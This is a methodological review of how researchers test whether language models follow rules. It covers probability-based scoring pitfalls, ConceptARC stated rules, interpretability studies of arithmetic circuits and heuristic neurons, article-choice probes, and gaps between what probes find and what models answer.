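Researchers often compare the probabilities a model gives to a correct answer and a wrong one, instead of reading the answer it produces. This can make a model look as if it usually answers correctly when it does not. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 20 per cent and each of 16 wrong answers 5 per cent. The correct answer has the higher probability in every comparison, but if the model's answers are sampled from these probabilities, about four out of five will be wrong.

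In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) describes how this problem undid the main argument of the paper's first version. Krestnikov had trained small transformers on mathematics problems that appeared equally often with correct and incorrect solutions. When all the incorrect solutions to a type of problem followed a single false rule, the model preferred the correct solution in 47 per cent of pairs. When each incorrect solution followed one of two false rules, chosen at random, the figure rose to 79 per cent. Krestnikov took this as evidence that models favour the truth because false systems with unpredictable errors are harder to encode.

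But a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data would behave in much the same way. It gives half of the probability to the correct solution and splits the other half between the two false ones, so the correct one is the most probable. Krestnikov rejected this explanation on the grounds that it predicts a score near 100 per cent, but it does so only if the model splits the probability cleanly. A partial split can produce a score of 79 per cent.

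The revised test adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the false rules could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent, however many wrong solutions there are. The share was 47.9 per cent with one false rule and 47.8 per cent with two, so the jump had disappeared, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

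In another experiment, where the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters still showed some preference for correct solutions. It ranked the correct solution above the one wrong solution from its training data in 87.4 per cent of pairs. Of the total probability it assigned to the two solutions, 77.6 per cent went to the correct one. Against every error that could have occurred, about 12 per problem, the correct solution's share was 59.0 per cent. The original comparison, with only one wrong solution, therefore exaggerated a small but real effect.

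The summed share is harder to interpret for very small models, because they assign some probability to solutions they have never seen. After training on error-free data, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution only 64.1 per cent of the probability in a related test, compared with 99.7 per cent for the model with 86 million. A low share in a small model may therefore reflect poor learning, so researchers need a model trained on error-free data for comparison.

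Looking only at a model's top answer does not avoid the problem. The estimator in the addition example gives each correct total a probability of about 8 per cent, but that is more than it gives any other number, so it would get all 441 missing sums right if it always gave its most probable answer. Sampling several answers, or reading the probabilities, would show that it spreads most of its probability over other numbers.

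### How to test a claim about errors

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model adds in columns but sometimes drops the carry from the units.

1. Before looking at any answers, write down the exact error that each account predicts for each question. For 57 + 58, a dropped carry gives 105 and copying the nearest known sum gives 118.
2. Remove questions on which the accounts agree, such as 49 + 51, and include sums with and without carries at the same distance from the training data.
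3. Run simple programs for copying and estimating on the same questions, and score them in the same way as the model. If they come equally close to the correct answers, stop using closeness as evidence.
4. Sample several answers to each question, or add up the probability of all the wrong answers, so that a correct top answer does not hide the others.
5. Count how many errors match the predicted answer exactly, and compare the count with chance, as for errors that fall on a planted answer option. If 40 errors were spread evenly over the 20 wrong answers within 10 of the correct one, about two would match by luck.
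6. Report the errors that no account predicts, and test any new pattern among them on fresh questions.
7. Change the supposed cause. If the model drops carries, 57 + 58 should cause more errors than 51 + 54, even after the researcher adds both sums' close neighbours to the training data. If the errors disappear once those neighbours are there, the model was probably relying on similar sums.

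## Checking stated rules and internal mechanisms

Different methods can give the same answers to every question on a finite test. Suppose a program adds numbers of up to five digits in columns, but loses any carry that has to travel from the units through every other column, as in 38,472 + 61,528. Such a carry occurs only when the units add up to at least 10 and each of the other four columns adds up to exactly 9. The probability is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about one in 22,000. A test of 1,000 random sums would contain no such case about 96 per cent of the time, and the faulty program would then give the same answers as a correct one. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes a real network with this type of flaw, which did badly on a rare class of sums.

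Conflict items can only distinguish between explanations of a model's behavior that the test builder has thought of. Researchers can look for other explanations by prompting the model to state its rule or by examining its internal computation.

### Asking for the rule

ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC, with 480 test grids built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for both the output grid and the rule behind it. The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and could run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study in which people saw images.

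The researchers sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle is about, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. The last four columns of the table divide up the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (images) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
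| o3 (text) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (text) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

About a fifth of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended rule, compared with about 3 per cent of people's. The size of the gap between people and models depends on the human rules that nobody could classify. On 55 per cent of all the puzzles, o3 gave both a correct grid and an intended rule. The human figure is at least 54 per cent, and about two-thirds if the unclassified rules split in the same proportions as the classified ones.

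In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and Gemini's grid for the test item was wrong. In another puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in an overlapping pile. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because a partly covered shape shows fewer cells, but it could fail if a hollow shape is on top.

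Both of these are rules the designers did not intend, but they are still rules because a few features decide the answer. A high share of unintended rules is therefore not in itself evidence of analogy.

Some "rules" come close to analogy because they only list one case per example. In one puzzle, a grey shape serves as the template for a coloured one. o3 ignored the template and linked the final shape to the number of coloured cells in each example. Such a rule amounts to "with this many cells, draw the first shape; with that many, draw the second". It fits every example because it has an entry for each, but it doesn't cover any other number. Beger and colleagues report that such rules can still produce a correct test grid by coincidence.

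People might use the digits too if they saw the puzzles as text, but nobody has tested this. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, it also gave unintended rules for 19 per cent of its correct grids, although it may have used Python to turn the images into digits.

In a preliminary experiment on the original ARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 and 81 per cent in two runs to 63 and 67 per cent. They conclude that the model had become too dependent on the usual digits. But rows of unusual symbols may also be harder for a model to read, as they may have been in the letter-string puzzles. Randomly assigning the digits to colours would be a better control, because it would keep the familiar digits and remove any accidental pattern in their order.

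### Right rule, wrong grid

When the puzzles were shown as images, the models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 stated an intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right. The figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent for Gemini, and 14.4 and 6.9 per cent for Claude. The models often misread the picture, for example getting the grid size wrong, and between 49 and 77 per cent of their answers contained a visual error. Scoring only the grids would have underestimated how often these models found the rule.

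With text too, Claude stated an intended rule for about 30 per cent of the grids it got wrong. A few of these grids may have been wrong only in format, since Claude's accuracy rose from 55.0 to 59.2 per cent when the researchers accepted other ways of writing the grid.

The rule a model states for one answer may not be a strategy it uses consistently. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs only 54 to 56 per cent of the time. Some of that variation may come from how researchers classified the rules, because pairs who classified the same rules agreed about 85 per cent of the time.

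### A stated rule may not be the one used

The models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90 per cent of cases. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules reflect the models' reasoning. It is weak evidence, because a rule can match an answer without having produced it. Some of the programs that LeGris and colleagues fitted to people's errors matched them in this way.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one part of the network estimates the total and another works out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. That method does give 95, so checking the explanation against the answer would not reveal that the model used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's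 written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them.

The two methods make different errors. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true total. If it is too low by more than that, the model will output 85, and if it is too high, 105. Dropping the carry in column addition also gives 85, so that answer does not show that a model adds in columns. An answer of 105 would be evidence that it estimates.

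Researchers can test a rule that a model states by writing new items on which that rule and the likely alternatives give different answers, then checking which answers the model gives. For example, if Gemini really sorts shapes by size, it should remove the two smallest even when both are in the middle of the grid.

### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers can also look inside the model. They record its activations, the numbers that its units (neurons) produce as it processes an input, and look for a circuit, a small group of components that performs one task. To check whether the model uses the circuit, they remove or replace parts of it and see whether the answers change.

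The classic case is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The transformer learned addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 = 7, after training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network represents each number *a* as a position on a circle, using the cosine and sine of *wa*. The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, which sets how far round the circle each step goes. It then combines the positions of *a* and *b* with a standard identity:

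cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one, so a little noise could reverse their ranking. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on others.

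Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others. These results are much stronger evidence for a rule than a test score is, because they show which computation the answers depend on.

They also followed the circuit through training. The network soon fitted its training pairs, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data to do well on the test pairs. The circuit had been forming gradually before that, and test accuracy jumped only as training removed the memorised answers. For a while, the network held both memorised cases and a mechanism that could generalise, but its low test accuracy reflected only the memorised cases.

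### Many narrow heuristics

The mechanisms in language models looked much less orderly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 and GPT-J, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They found that about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of Llama 3's performance on these problems. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others depended, for example, on whether the first number was even.

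These heuristics can solve the problem only in combination. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours those from 140 to 165, and a third favours those that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets support from all three.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off all the neurons that shared a heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several heuristics support each answer.

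"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. Each heuristic is a narrow rule that depends on only one or two features of the problem, so the collection is more like the Minimal Generalization Learner than a nearest-neighbour learner. But the researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves and counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped sufficiently with one of them. They may have missed a more general method that these patterns are part of.

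### What researchers have found since

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for such a method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a kind of helix, which combines the number's size with its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models appear to add by rotating positions on this helix, much as Nanda and colleagues' network does. Removing the helix from GPT-J harmed addition about as much as removing the model's whole representation of the number.

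The two accounts may describe the same neurons. If a neuron responds most strongly to results ending in 8, its activity peaks every ten numbers, so it could be responding to one of the circles. A neuron that responds most strongly to a range of results could be responding to the number's size. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes how language models do arithmetic as an open question.

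*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers can miss a rule by looking for it in the wrong form. The network it studies multiplies numbers on a clock by turning multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which is 5 more than 7.) Earlier researchers had used an analysis suited to addition. It produced a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that networks multiply by a messier method than they use to add.

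Networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different ways of adding. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in image-generating networks.

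Other studies test whether a model reuses its arithmetic on different material. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting that to February. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models and found a small set of neurons that all three formats share. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors.

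Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures do not come from separate circuits for each format. The shared neurons support this, but the repairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the copied activations come from layers where the correct answer is already readable. Copying them may just supply the answer. The repairs show that the model can use a result from these neurons in the failing format, but they don't explain why it failed to produce one there.

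### Choosing between "a" and "an"

English speakers choose "a" or "an" by the sound of the next word, not its spelling, which is why they say "a university" and "an hour". A language model trained only on text could have memorised the article for each word or learned a property that many words share. Kim and Lee (2026) investigated this in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, using three models with one to three billion parameters.

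Kim and Lee trained a classifier to separate words that take "an" from those that take "a", using the embeddings of about 9,000 words and word fragments whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, and its weights define a direction along which the two groups differ. They then tested the classifier on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where going by the first letter always gives the wrong article. It got 41 out of 41 right in Llama, 39 out of 41 in Qwen and 49 out of 50 in Gemma. After they removed this one direction from the embeddings, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

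Next came a version of the wug test. Kim and Lee generated 500 invented tokens by drawing embeddings that statistically resemble those of real words. They removed each token's component along the direction and put back a chosen amount:

edited embedding = embedding without the component + *α* × direction

They put each token into a Chinese sentence, asked each model to translate the sentence into English, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". As *α* increased, all three models shifted from "a" to "an". The versions of each token differed only in *α*, so overall resemblance to known words cannot explain the shift.

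In ordinary text, a model has to choose the article before it writes the next word. Kim and Lee found that the later layers already contain a prediction of that word. When they changed the prediction along the same direction, the models switched articles in up to 84 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Editing invented tokens had similar effects in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

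These edits are good evidence that one feature controls the choice of article, as in rule-based generalisation. It is less certain that this feature represents pronunciation. Kim and Lee labelled words by the articles they take in Wikipedia, so the direction could mark words that tend to follow "an". Training could have set that mark separately for each common word, including "hour". The invented tokens show that the models use the mark, but not how a new word would acquire it, because Kim and Lee set it themselves. A better test would use words that appear in the training data but never after "a" or "an". Kim and Lee do not claim that the models apply a symbolic rule.

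They also asked the models whether the invented word began with a vowel or a consonant sound. Moving along the direction affected the answers only weakly and inconsistently. This result fits the idea that the direction marks "an" at least as well as the idea that it represents sound. It also shows that a model's answers about a rule can be a poor guide to the feature that controls its behaviour.

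### When activations and answers disagree

A classifier can also find information in a model's activations that the model does not use in its answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared what classifiers found with what the model answered on two kinds of analogy. One task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. The other was to find parallel phrases in Latin sermons by Augustine, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every true match ranks above every false one.

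| Method | Sermons | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a small Llama model's activations | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| The same Llama model, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Distance between phrases alone | 0.98 | not tested |

McGovern and colleagues take the gap on the sermons as a sign that the small model has knowledge it cannot use when prompted. But parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a program that uses only the distance between them does better than the classifier (last row). Activations also reflect each phrase's position in the sermon, so the classifier may have used position too. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove this clue, so the gap may exist because the classifier had information about position that the prompted model lacked.

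The gap disappeared on the stories, where position cannot help. To show that a model represents a parallel that its answers don't reflect, researchers would need a classifier that still works on phrases at equal distances. They would then need to change the activations and see whether the answers change accordingly, as Kim and Lee did with the articles.

### A rule over which range?

Even a complete description of a circuit may not settle whether a model uses a rule, because the answer can depend on the range of inputs. Someone who adds in columns uses a lookup table for single digits and a rule for longer numbers. The same may be true of the part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that finds the last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ht0324's blog review of Anthropic's full paper, describes a component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. This component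 is an entry in a table, but it applies to both 36 + 59 and 136 + 259.

If the range of inputs is small enough, the distinction between a rule and a lookup table can disappear. For example, a table with eight entries fully specifies parity on three cells.

The way a model represents numbers can also limit the range over which an explanation holds. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so their account of how it adds numbers from 0 to 99 may not hold for 150 + 130. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers encoded as a single token, which in Llama 3 means numbers up to about 1,000. Neither study shows how a model adds two ten-digit numbers, where it has to produce the answer as several tokens.

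The training data also matter. Hu and colleagues found holes in transformers similar to Nanda and colleagues' network when they removed a square of sums from the training data. Researchers who report that a network adds by rotation should therefore state the numbers, format and training data for which this holds. With GPT-J, for example, they could compare near misses and removed cases on either side of 100 to see whether how it generalises changes at the same point as its representation.
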